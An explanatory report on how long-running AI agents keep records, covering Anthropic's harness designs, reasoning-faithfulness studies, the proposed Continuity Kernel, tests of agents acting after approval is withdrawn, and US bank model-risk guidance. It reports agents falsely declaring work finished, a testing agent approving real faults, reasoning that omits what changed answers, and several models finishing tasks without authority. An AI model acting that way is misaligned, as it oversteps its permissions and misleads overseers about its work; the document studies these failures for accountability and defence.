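Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compares its coding agents, which have to resume work over days, to engineers who work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. When the company asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a copy of its chat website from a short prompt, the agent failed in two ways, even with compaction. It often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context space halfway through a feature. In the next session, the agent had to guess what had happened and spend time getting the application to work again. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that much had already been built and declare the job finished.

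Anthropic's solution was to use the first session to set up records for later ones. The agent writes a start-up script, a progress file and a list of required features. For the chat website, the list had more than 200 entries, all initially marked as failing. The agent also starts a history in Git, a version-control system that stores successive versions of the files, called commits, with a note on each change.

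A summary of the method on the conference site AI Engineer describes how later sessions begin. The agent:

1. finds its working directory and reads the progress file;
2. runs the start-up script and a quick test to confirm that the application works;
3. picks one feature that does not yet pass its tests;
4. starts to build it.

The quick test lets the agent check the previous session's notes, which may be wrong, against the software before adding anything. Anthropic also chose JSON, a structured data format, for the feature list because its models were less likely to overwrite it than a text document, although the format cannot prevent overwriting.

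Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, applied a similar method to a program that predicts properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, worked on it for a few days. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, recommends recording failed approaches in the progress file, along with why they failed, because later sessions will otherwise try them again. The example entry, which names two methods for solving equations, is "Tried using Tsit5 for the perturbation ODE, system is too stiff. Switched to Kvaerno5."

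### What a new employee could learn a year later

Mishra-Sharma's experience suggests that people as well as agents can learn from such records. Cosmology is not his main field, but he learned "a surprising amount" of the physics by following the commits and looking up what he did not recognise. He also had Claude reconstruct how the program's accuracy had changed during the project. This is only one person's account, and he had set up the project himself, which gave him background that someone arriving a year later would lack.

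The records can also make the work look better tested than it was. For a while, Mishra-Sharma's agent ran its tests with only one set of physical values, so a passing result from that period covered much less than the program was meant to do. A new employee would need to read the tests to discover this.

Anthropic's guide to prompting its Claude 4 models contains sample records for a software project. The status file lists 200 tests, of which 150 pass, 25 fail and 25 have not started. The progress notes list two completed repairs, the next failure to investigate, and a warning against removing tests because functionality could go missing. A new employee could find the next task within minutes. But neither file records who asked for the software or why those 200 tests define success. Elsewhere, Anthropic suggests that developers give the model a rule similar to the warning, but the notes don't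 include a source for it, so a reader could not tell whether a manager had imposed it or the agent had thought of it.

The reason for a goal matters when somebody wants to change the goal. Mishra-Sharma aimed for results within 0.1 per cent of those from an established program because that is how closely the two standard programs in the field usually agree. A successor who finds only the number might relax it to save time, or spend weeks pursuing greater precision that has no scientific use.

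Authority is even harder to trace when the agent can change its own instructions. In Mishra-Sharma's method, Claude can edit the main instruction file as it works. Git can show when a line changed if the agent committed the change, but if the agent and the researcher commit through the same account, the history may not show which of them made it. The method doesn't require a person to approve a new instruction before later sessions follow it.

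Slack's Journal has a category for decisions, but its example concerns how to run the investigation, such as whether to focus on logins or network traffic. The published extracts do not show who, if anyone, allowed the Director to close an alert without a person's approval, or whether an engineer accepted the advice to change the detection rule. If an engineer narrowed the rule and a real attack later got past it, the company would need to know who made the change and whether that person had seen the gaps in the evidence.

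A newcomer would also need to know which agents existed at the time. An "endpoint expert" appears in the Journal but is not among the four that Slack listed in December 2025, while in the Review the search of 6,046 events is attributed to the Cloud Expert. Slack edited the extracts to make them more general, which may explain the mismatch.

### Records that disappear when models improve

Agents write these notes so that later sessions can continue, and developers may drop them when a new model can work without them. In March 2026 Anthropic described a system in which one agent built an application and another tested it. Before each stage, the two agents agreed in writing what "done" would mean. For one stage of a program for making video games, they listed 27 criteria. A later reader could learn from these agreements what standard the work had to meet, though no person had approved them.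 After the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic removed the separate stages, so the agents no longer needed an agreement before each one.

Performance tests may not give developers a reason to keep fuller records either. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Wang, 2026) found, as Salle and colleagues did, that making removed text recoverable did not improve results. The models rarely used it. An auditor might use the same text often, but a coding benchmark does not measure that.

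Where an agent keeps its notes can also change. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, the company's coding product once relied on a single instruction file to carry information between sessions and now also uses memory, saved documents and reusable sets of instructions. A new employee who knew only about the original file could miss most of what guided the agent. An organisation that wants these records for accountability has to specify what to keep and where, even if the agent works equally well without them.

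### Whether the agent's stated reasons are the real ones

Even a complete Journal may not explain why the Director acted as it did, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that had little influence on its choice. The Journal entry at 09:40:47 mentions the Experts' agreement and the confidence score before the decision to conclude. These appear to explain the decision, but they may not be what led to it.

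Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and a note written for other agents differs from the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so these rates do not apply directly to Slack's Journal. But they show that a sensible explanation can omit something that changed the outcome.

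Written reasoning can still reveal mistakes. In early tests of Anthropic's application-building system, the testing agent would find a real fault, talk itself into treating it as minor, and approve the work. A developer discovered this by reading the agent's logs and then rewrote its instructions. An investigator can use reasoning like this as evidence that something went wrong, but should be more cautious about taking a tidy explanation as proof that a decision was sound.

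The usual reply is that an organisation does not have to rely on the agent's account, because other software can record what went into the model, which tools it called and what came back. Slack's system streams events from each investigation to a central store, and staff can inspect every model call in detail. In the kernel-module case, an Expert could honestly report that it had found no relevant events, but the record of its tool call would show that it had searched the wrong path.

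Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes a stronger separation between an agent and its log. In an earlier design, the session log sat in the same computing environment as the agent's other components, so the session was lost if that environment failed. Now the software that runs the agent appends each event to a log outside both that environment and the model's context window. The agent can reread earlier events even after compaction has removed them from its context.

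For agents that work indefinitely, the log should also include the event that started each piece of work. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) recommends that all these events, including scheduled tasks and messages from other software, go through an inbox that tracks their status. If each source calls the agent directly, a crash can lose an event. The organisation might then have no record that the agent had work to do.

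A log of this kind shows what happened but doesn't settle why. An investigator can narrow down the reason by changing one of the stored inputs and running the step again. For example, Slack could lower the Timeline's score from 0.83 to 0.5 and see whether the Director still closes the case. Slack's design makes this test easier because each agent starts from a small set of documents instead of a long conversation. But the same model may answer differently on different runs, so the test shows how much the score tends to matter, not what caused the original decision. The test is also impossible if the supplier has withdrawn the model.

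For the family with the two-year-old, a good log could show the ombudsman that the housing agent had the exception in its instructions, looked up the child's age and still chose the slow queue. The log would not show whether the agent made this mistake by misreading the age or by failing to apply the exception, and an explanation the agent wrote afterwards could be wrong about that.

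## A proposal to control which stored information an agent may act on

An agent that resumes from saved notes may find an entry that was correct and properly approved when written but is now out of date. In their June 2026 survey of such agents, Ding and colleagues argue that better memory won't solve this. A longer context window or better search helps an agent find an entry, but not determine whether it may still act on that entry. Two months later, *Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) proposed the Continuity Kernel, a layer that controls which changes to stored information take effect.

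### Six questions about one saved approval

Suppose the housing department also has an agent that orders repairs. In January the agent saves the note "Repairs manager approved Northside Builders for damp repairs, up to £10,000 per order, until 31 December." The manager moves to another department in June. In July the agent finds the note and orders £9,500 of work.

The agent has recalled the note perfectly, but that doesn't settle whether it should have placed the order. Ding and colleagues propose six questions to ask about any stored item:

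| Question | What it asks about the approval | What the note tells the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who allows the agent to rely on it, and does that still hold? | A repairs manager approved it, but not whether the approval outlasts that manager |
| Scope | Which firm, work and agents does it cover? | One firm and damp repairs, but not which agents may use it |
| Mutability | Can it change or expire? | It ends on 31 December, but not who may change it sooner |
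| Provenance | Where did it come from? | Nothing; the source could be a signed form or the agent's own summary |
| Recoverability | Which orders relied on it, and can the department reverse them? | Nothing |
| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy or permission to act? | It reads like permission, but may only report a conversation |

Knowing that the manager left in June would not fully answer the first question, because the department might treat the approval as belonging to the post rather than to the manager. Someone has to decide which rule applies and store it where the agent's software can check it.

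The questions overlap. Provenance is often the evidence for authority, and the more an item allows an agent to do, the stronger the answers to the other questions need to be. A mistaken note about when a tenant prefers phone calls does little harm, but a mistaken record of permission to spend may lead to orders that nobody can cancel. Ding and colleagues describe a stored item as a record with eight fields: its content, a time stamp and one field for each of the six questions. They say most memory systems explicitly represent only the content.

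### From writing to rollback

The survey divides the life of a stored item into ten stages. Ding and colleagues examined 435 works, and the last column shows how many deal with each stage. Many works count towards several stages.

| Stage | What happens to the approval | Works |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | The agent reads the manager's email | 68 |
| Write | It saves a note | 200 |
| Validate | The system checks the manager's authority before the note can take effect | 87 |
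| Organise | The system indexes the note or merges it into a summary | 128 |
| Retrieve | The agent finds it when a repair comes up | 269 |
| Act | The agent places an order and records which note it relied on | 141 |
| Update | A new limit replaces the old one | 127 |
| Forget | The system deletes the note and everything derived from it | 66 |
| Audit | Somebody traces an order back to the approval | 88 |
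| Rollback | The department finds the orders that relied on a bad approval and reverses what it can | 27 |

Five rules, which the survey calls invariants, should hold throughout:

- *Authority monotonicity*: an item can influence an action only under permission that is still in force, and that permission never silently widens again.
- *Scope non-expansion*: approval for one firm does not become approval for every firm when the system merges notes.
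- *Deletion propagation*: deleting an item also removes it from summaries, search indexes and other copies.
- *Provenance preservation*: a summary keeps enough about its sources for somebody to check and correct it.
- *Rollback traceability*: every action keeps a link to the items that justified it.

The last rule depends on records made months before anyone needs them. If the agent places an order without recording that it relied on the January note, the department cannot later list the orders that a faulty approval affected. The rules can also conflict with other good record-keeping practices. A ledger that nobody can alter is excellent for audit, but it prevents the department from deleting information on request, and Ding and colleagues found no work that resolves this conflict.

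### What the 435 works and the pilot test show

Ding and colleagues began with 97 surveys and closely related works and added 338 more in fifteen rounds of searching. They labelled each work by type, subject, life-cycle stage and which of the six questions it addressed. Authority was addressed by the fewest works, 72. Many of the searches targeted authority, deletion and rollback, so the low counts are probably not due to searching only mainstream memory research.

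The labels are rough. A second coder labelled 236 of the works without seeing the first coder's labels, and the two agreed on 82 per cent of the stage labels and 74 per cent of the labels for the six questions. At least one coder marked 19 of these works for rollback, but both marked only 11. The figure of 27 is therefore imprecise, but labelling errors could not plausibly explain the gap between 27 and 269. The 27 also combine easy and hard cases, from restoring a stored fact to undoing a payment. None of the 435 works reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had become corrupted, or what it cost. These are counts of published research, so they do not show how many products can reverse a decision.

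The researchers also built a pilot test covering nine kinds of problems, such as a permission withdrawn before a restart or an instruction hidden in a tool's output. The test has separate scores for whether a system does what it should, such as blocking a task whose permission has lapsed, and whether it avoids leaks, such as revealing a deleted address.

| System | Duties met (of 15) | Leak checks passed (of 41) |
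|---|---|---|
| Program that applies the test's rules directly | 15 | 41 |
| No memory at all | 0 | 41 |
| Three systems that store the full text of events | 7 each | 40 each |
| System that extracts short facts from events | 4 | 38 |
| Mem0, a memory package for agents | 3 | 36 |

The system with no memory leaks nothing because it stores nothing, which is why the scores have to be separate. The three full-text systems found text in different ways but failed at the same duties, including pointing out a conflict between two people's instructions and logging a reversal. Extracting short facts gave worse results because it dropped details about permissions and deletions.

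These results are weak evidence about products. The perfect score shows only that a program can meet the duties. The other systems had no fields for a permission's current status or a list of reversals, and Ding and colleagues did not test whether adding them would close the gap. The tests also used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, to read the stored text.

### Two agents and one supplier limit

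The Continuity Kernel starts from the idea that storing something does not make it authoritative. The storage may contain old versions, drafts and rejected changes, but only the current accepted version and whatever it links to have authority. AI models, tools and people can propose changes to that version, and only the kernel can make them. A change goes through four steps:

1. A component submits a signed proposal that states the change, the exact version it starts from and the evidence it needs.
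2. A trusted service gathers the evidence and prepares the new version. Slow work, such as calling a model or waiting for a person, happens here.
3. In one short database transaction, the kernel runs 17 checks against the records as they stand at that moment.
4. It records one of four results: commit, reject, quarantine or defer. Only a commit changes the accepted version.

The kernel checks, among other things, that the proposal's identifier belongs to whoever submitted it, that the starting version is still current, and that no effect of the change has already happened under the same identifier. It checks authority against the rules in force before the change, so a proposal cannot grant itself the permission it needs. It also checks twice that the relevant facts are still current, the second time just before it assembles the new version.

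In the housing department, suppose version 41 of the stored information sets the limit for Northside Builders at £10,000 and lets the repairs manager approve changes. When the manager moves in June, version 42 gives that power to the successor. Two agents, one for purchasing and one for contracts, then try to change the limit:

| Proposal | Starts from | Approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent: raise it to £15,000 | Version 41 | Former manager | Reject, because version 42 is now current |
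| Purchasing agent: the same change again | Version 42 | Former manager | Reject, because the former manager can no longer approve it |
| Contracts agent: lower it to £8,000 | Version 42 | New manager | Commit, which creates version 43 |
| Purchasing agent: raise it to £12,000 | Version 43 | New manager, but the approvals system is down | Defer |
| Contracts agent: raise it to £80,000 | Version 43 | New manager | Quarantine, because department policy holds back very large increases |

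Without the version and authority checks, the first proposal could have raised the limit on the word of someone who no longer had the job. The version check also handles ordinary race conditions. If both agents prepare valid changes from version 43, the first to commit creates version 44, and the other has to start again from version 44.

Each result is final for that proposal. To try again after a deferral, the purchasing agent must submit a new proposal linked to the old one. If it never received the answer, it can look up the result under the original identifier without risking a second change.

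### What an auditor could check later

The kernel writes a receipt for every result, recording the proposal, the outcome, the deciding reason and the evidence available then. The receipt for a commit also identifies the previous version, the authority rules that applied and the effects of the change. A year later, an auditor could trace version 43 back to version 42 and find the new manager's approval and the rules that made it valid. The same facts might be in logs and notes, but somebody would have to piece them together.

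The checks run in a fixed order and stop at the first failure, so the receipt for the first proposal gives the outdated version as the reason for rejection and marks the later authority check as not evaluated. The receipt therefore does not show whether the former manager's approval was otherwise valid.

He and Yu also distinguish four levels of proof. At the first, an auditor checks that a receipt is well formed and has a valid signature, and at the second, that the signature comes from a trusted kernel. Neither check proves that the change took effect, because the database transaction may have failed after the kernel signed. At the third level, the auditor reruns the decision from the original inputs, which is possible only if the department has kept those inputs and the software versions that processed them. The fourth requires proof that the receipt and the change are in the durable record.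 If the department deletes old proposals, the kernel can still stop anyone reusing their identifiers, but an auditor can no longer rerun the decisions about them.

In October the same researchers described a test for this later review in *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (He and Yu, 2026). The test classifies a recorded change as valid, invalid or indeterminate. "Indeterminate" covers missing evidence, which an auditor should not treat as proof of wrongdoing. Their software gave the expected answer in all 576 test cases. A simple check of how similar the old and new text were would have accepted 60 per cent of the invalid changes.

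He and Yu generated those cases themselves and do not claim that the result carries over to deployed systems. The design requires auditors to judge an old change by the policy in force at the time, but the software does not retrieve that policy, so somebody has to supply the right version. This gap matters particularly for long programmes.

### Going back to an earlier version

Suppose the new manager decides that £8,000 was a mistake and wants the old limit back. Reloading all of version 41 would restore the £10,000 limit but also the former manager's power to approve changes. The proposal by He and Yu avoids this by creating a new version that copies only selected content from the old one. Current authority and policy stay in place, withdrawn permissions stay withdrawn, and the £8,000 limit remains in the history.

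The kernel cannot take back an order that the builder has already received. Ding and colleagues warn of a related problem, in which an agent restarts from a saved checkpoint and writes a slightly different request for something it has already done. The supplier's system may treat that request as a new order. The kernel accepts each effect identifier only once, so it blocks a retry that uses the same identifier, but it has no obvious way to recognise a retry that uses a new one. Ding and colleagues found no benchmark for the hardest version of this problem, in which an agent retries an irreversible action after the permission for it has lapsed.

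The kernel applies the same caution when one piece of software replaces another. It removes the old writer's access before activating the new one. If something crashes in between, neither can write for a while, which is safer than letting both write at once.

### 2,808,230 states and no violation

To check the design, He and Yu wrote a simplified version as a Python program and had a computer try every sequence of up to seven steps that the program allowed. The steps included competing proposals, expired evidence, changes of writer and attempts by a hostile participant to authorise itself. The search reached 2,808,230 different states, and none broke any of the rules the researchers had encoded.

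This is stronger than ordinary testing, in which engineers choose which sequences to try. Within its limits, the search rules out any combination of steps that would, for example, let two changes replace the same version. But the model had only one active set of records, 13 proposal identifiers and 4 effect identifiers. Faults could still exist that need eight steps or break a rule nobody encoded. Longer searches soon need much more computation, since the seventh step produced about five times as many new states as the sixth.

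The model also treats each commit as a single indivisible event. In a real deployment, whether this holds depends on the database, which might crash partway through a commit. He and Yu list nine assumptions behind their safety claims, including that no software can bypass the kernel, that signing keys stay secret and that the storage saves either the whole change or none of it. An administrator who can edit the database directly would violate the assumption that nothing bypasses the kernel.

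The kernel also doesn't control copies of stored information in an agent's prompt, its temporary storage or its tools' private data. If the purchasing agent has copied the £10,000 limit into a progress file like those that Anthropic's coding agents use, it may keep using that figure after version 43 takes effect.

The kernel can also commit a bad decision. If the new manager misreads £8,000 as £80,000 and approves it, and no policy holds back large increases, the change can pass every check. He and Yu acknowledge that a policy may approve a false memory. A faulty policy is worse, because the kernel would apply it consistently, as Australia's penalty software did with mistranslated rules.

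The Python model took about 32 microseconds per step on average. That excludes the time a real database and network would add, and He and Yu warn that the checks would need optimising in a busy system. Most of the effort would probably go into routing every change through the kernel, keeping the authority records current and storing enough evidence to rerun old decisions. The department would also have to accept that work sometimes stops because the kernel cannot obtain a required approval.

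### Evidence from products and agents

He and Yu report no deployment of the kernel. Agents can run for long periods without it. In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) describe one that worked for ten days from files and "standing decisions" by the person in charge, but they did not test whether it would notice that a decision was out of date.

The evidence that the underlying problem is real is better. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about since-fixed faults in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval remained in force after a change that should have ended it. For example, OpenClaw could run an approved script after somebody had rewritten it, or carry out a queued action after its operator had tightened the policy. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the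 product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments that the user could not see. The advisories show that such faults occurred in real products, but not how often they caused harm.

Santos-Grueiro also tested how five models behave when authority changes during a task. The instructions said that the agent could make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the test withdrew the approval or altered something it depended on. The table shows how often the agent finished the task anyway, without authority:

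| Model | No notice of the change | Notice of the change | Tool for checking the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter blocked some requests. The first column is partly unfair to the agents, since in many runs they could not have discovered the change. But in the 14 runs where their ordinary tools could have revealed it, GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead without authority in 8 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 9.

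A notice worked much better than a tool that the agent had to call itself. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in only 12. So an organisation that only gives its agents access to an up-to-date list of approvals is relying on them to check it.

Task scores can hide the problem here too. In three tasks from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tests, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before the agent made its first change. Four of the five models completed every task without authority, and the official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

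### Checking authority when the action happens

Santos-Grueiro's own design checks the action rather than the stored information. In the supplier example, the Continuity Kernel protects the record of the limit, while in this design the ordering system checks each order as it goes through. Each order needs at least one complete justification that is valid at that moment and covers exactly that order.

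The word "complete" matters because separate checks can each pass even when nobody has approved the whole. Suppose the manager approved a builder's first quote and never withdrew that approval, then approved a second quote but later rejected it. A system that checks separately for a live approval and a current quote will find both, although the approval is for the first quote. Santos-Grueiro's design requires the approval and the quote to belong together.

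He proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that every action in his model that passes through the protected system has a valid justification. The proof assumes that the policy lists every relevant fact, and it does not cover crash recovery or policy changes. The working version added less than a millisecond on average to requests that took about 50 milliseconds, a more realistic overhead figure than the one for the Continuity Kernel. When one service holds the approval and another carries out the action, the first issues a short-lived, single-use reservation. If the manager then withdraws approval, the reservation still works until it expires.

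Two other designs address different parts of the same process. *OpenKedge* (2026) turns each approved request into a contract that specifies the permitted action, the resources it may affect and how long it lasts. The agent then works under a temporary identity limited to that contract, and the system keeps a chain of evidence from the original request to the result. *AID-Guard* (2026) focuses on crashes. It keeps the state of every authorisation in a database, so a restarted system can check whether it has already used a one-time permission. If a supplier never replied to an order, AID-Guard looks up the outcome or repeats exactly the same request under the same identifier, rather than assuming that the order failed.

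## US bank guidance on inventories and documentation for models

The Continuity Kernel and similar designs are recent and largely untested in real organisations. US banks have managed long-lived models for much longer, mainly with lists, independent reviews and written files.

In banking, a model is a method that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. A bank may use a credit model for years, and some loans approved with it will last longer. The developer chooses the data, assumptions and method partly by judgement. If the developer leaves without recording those choices, the bank still has the formula but may not know when to stop relying on it.

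The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on examining credit-scoring models in 1997. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve published broader guidance on *model risk*, the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's version is called SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks, adopted the 2011 guidance in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

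SR 11-7 called on banks to keep an inventory of their models, have each model validated by people who had not built it, and monitor its performance in use. The documentation had to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked and what its assumptions and limits were. The regulators wanted this partly for continuity of operations and partly so that banks could track the changes reviewers recommended, how the bank responded, and any exceptions it allowed to its own policies.

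### What replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve announced the change in letter SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the attached *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* sets out the new principles. How much work a model needs now depends on its *materiality*, which combines its purpose with how much of the bank's business relies on it. A bank may only need to identify an immaterial model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

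The agencies still consider it sound practice to specify who is responsible for each stage of a model's life and to address conflicts of interest, such as those between model builders and validators. When internal auditors are involved, they generally check whether these arrangements work rather than validate the models again.

Validation includes reviewing the model's design and assumptions, comparing its estimates with outcomes, and continuing to monitor it as products, customers and markets change. Banks normally validate a model before first using it. If a bank urgently needs a model sooner, the agencies suggest telling the people affected about its limitations and restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

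The new guidance keeps *effective challenge*, which means critical analysis by objective experts throughout a model's life. These experts need enough knowledge to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get something changed. An objection would not qualify if the people running the process could refuse it, as Fox and Cavanaugh refused McDonald's at the NEH.

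Banks also buy models from vendors, who may withhold the code, data or method. The agencies apply the same principles to these models. A bank should learn what it can about the design and development data, check the model's results over time, and document and justify any adjustments it makes to suit its business. When staff change, their replacements will need that record because the vendor's manual will not cover the bank's adjustments.

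The guidance covers documentation in two sentences. The agencies say documentation can "help maximize the likelihood of continuity of operations", including by helping to track recommendations, responses and exceptions. It can also help a bank manage repairs to a model. The guidance no longer includes the 2011 standard that documentation should be detailed enough for a reader unfamiliar with the model to understand it.

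| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Firmness | Set out what banks should do | Describes sound practice and sets no enforceable standards |
| Size of bank | No general threshold, though the effort depended on size and complexity | Most relevant above $30 billion in assets, and to smaller banks with significant model risk |
| Review frequency | A review of each model at least once a year | No fixed interval; timing depends on the model and how it changes |
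| Models in the inventory | In use, under development or recently retired | In use or under development |

The last row could matter to anyone investigating an old decision. For example, a borrower may complain about a loan after the bank has replaced the model that priced it. The new guidance doesn't mention retired models, though a bank can still keep them on its list.

The difference in firmness is smaller than it appears. The agencies say a bank will not face supervisory criticism for not complying with SR 26-2, but they cite existing regulations on the status of guidance, so this is not a special concession for models. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the same interpretation.

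The definition of "unsafe or unsound" is therefore important. In September 2026 the OCC and the FDIC completed a rule that defines the term and sets standards for issuing "matters requiring attention", the formal findings that examiners send to banks. Mondaq's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updates To Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* describes the rule as part of a wider move away from prescriptive supervision.

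### A credit model that changes hands

Suppose a bank with $60 billion in assets builds a model to estimate the chance that a personal loan will default within 12 months. The table follows the model over three years.

| When | What happens | What the bank records |
|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | An independent validator finds that the development data includes few self-employed borrowers | A recommendation to monitor this group separately and rebuild the model when there is enough data |
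| February, year 1 | The head of credit risk lets the bank use the model for self-employed applicants anyway | An exception for loans up to $20,000, with the reason and an expiry date of 30 June in year 3 |
| May, year 2 | The developer leaves | The successor's name in the inventory, next to the open recommendation and exception |
| January, year 3 | The successor compares predicted and actual defaults on the first year's loans | A failed check for self-employed borrowers, and the bank's response |
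| May, year 3 | The validator tests a rebuilt model, and the head of credit risk closes the exception | The test results, the new version and the closing date |

The bank's policy is to investigate when actual defaults exceed predicted defaults by more than 20 per cent, which is a ratio above 1.2. The January check gives these results:

| Borrowers | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual ÷ predicted |
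|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 18,000 | 540 | 546 | 1.01 |
| Self-employed | 2,000 | 60 | 96 | 1.60 |
| All | 20,000 | 600 | 642 | 1.07 |

The model passes for borrowers as a whole but fails for the self-employed. A successor who knew only the bank's general policy might have checked the overall result and found nothing wrong. The validator's recommendation from two years earlier gives a reason to check self-employed borrowers separately.

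The successor can immediately apply an *overlay*, an adjustment to the model's output. Multiplying the estimates for self-employed applicants by 1.6 would raise their average predicted default rate from 3 to 4.8 per cent. This is a temporary fix because it assumes that the model underestimates the risk by the same proportion for every self-employed borrower. The bank now has data on 2,000 such loans, so the successor can also rebuild the model, which is the second half of the recommendation.

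Before the exception is closed, the validator tests the rebuilt model so that the successor is not the only judge of the repair. The head of credit risk then decides whether the $20,000 limit still has a purpose. As with Mishra-Sharma's accuracy target, this requires a record of why the limit was set at that amount.

Most of the detail that helps this successor comes from the bank's own practice. Under SR 26-2, a bank's inventory should contain enough information to understand its models' risks, but the agencies do not list the fields to include. They mention tracking exceptions but do not suggest giving each one an owner or an expiry date. A bank could follow the guidance in general terms and still leave a successor with an exception that nobody remembers approving.

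### Generative AI, agents and fixed rules

SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and AI models, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The definition of a model also leaves out simple arithmetic and software that applies fixed rules, unless statistical, economic or financial theory underlies it. Australia's penalty software made no estimates but caused serious harm, and similar software at a bank would probably fall outside the guidance.

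The exclusions can apply to only part of a process. For example, a bank might use an agent to read applicants' payslips and enter their income into the credit model above. The guidance would cover the model but not the agent. A validator would still have a reason to examine the agent's work, because the quality of a model's inputs is part of the model's risk.

Banks still have to control the excluded tools. The same footnote states that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for anything the guidance does not cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that generative and agentic tools remain subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that in May Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, similarly expected other risk management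 and governance practices to support the adoption of these systems.

Critics object that this exclusion leaves banks to work out the hardest part themselves. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* raises this objection about agents in particular. A later American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, warns bankers against treating the exclusion as permission to ignore the risks. According to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

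The technical differences between generative AI and conventional models are a reasonable argument for testing them differently, but a weaker one for leaving generative AI out of the guidance altogether. A conventional credit model gives the same estimate every time it receives the same data. A generative system may not, and its supplier may change it without the bank's involvement, so ordinary validation may be insufficient. A bank can still list an agent, name its owner and record its exceptions before deciding how to validate it.

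### The case for lighter guidance

The OCC (2026) presented the new guidance as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and base examinations on risk. Practices that suit a large bank with hundreds of complex models may waste time at a small one with a few simple models. The OCC had already acted on this view in October 2025. ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025) reports that examiners would no longer give a community bank, which the OCC defines as one with less than $30 billion in assets, negative feedback solely because of how often or how widely it validated its models. The OCC also clarified that community banks did not have to validate models every year.

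Bowman has argued more broadly for lighter oversight of smaller institutions, as Randall (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms*. Simple models do need less testing, but a small bank may have only one employee who understands a particular model, and it could lose more than a large bank when that person leaves. If the model is stable, the bank can save work by validating it less often, with little harm. Cutting the notes for a successor saves much less work and may do more harm.

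Larger banks also wanted changes. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, called the 2011 guidance an effective foundation even for AI, but complained that regulators had not meaningfully updated it in nearly 15 years and argued that clearer guidance would reduce barriers to adopting AI. That delay also gives regulators a reason to be cautious about writing detailed rules for agents, since the rules could stay in force long after the technology had changed.

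### The request for information and the OCC's framework

When the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI in April, the OCC said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future". The request would invite comments without imposing rules, and would cover model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic systems. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still called it "planned" in July, and there was no sign of it by early December.

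In December the FDIC asked for comments on its examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. The request mentions agentic AI and asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of technology from well-controlled experiments. It could easily be mistaken for the three agencies' request on model risk management.

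Examiners have asked about agents despite the exclusion. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions checks. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that by October, examiners from all three agencies were asking whether banks could track and audit AI agents' decisions. Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

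On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). A recent executive order uses that term to mean artificial intelligence, so the framework also covers ordinary AI tools. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) calls it the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator.

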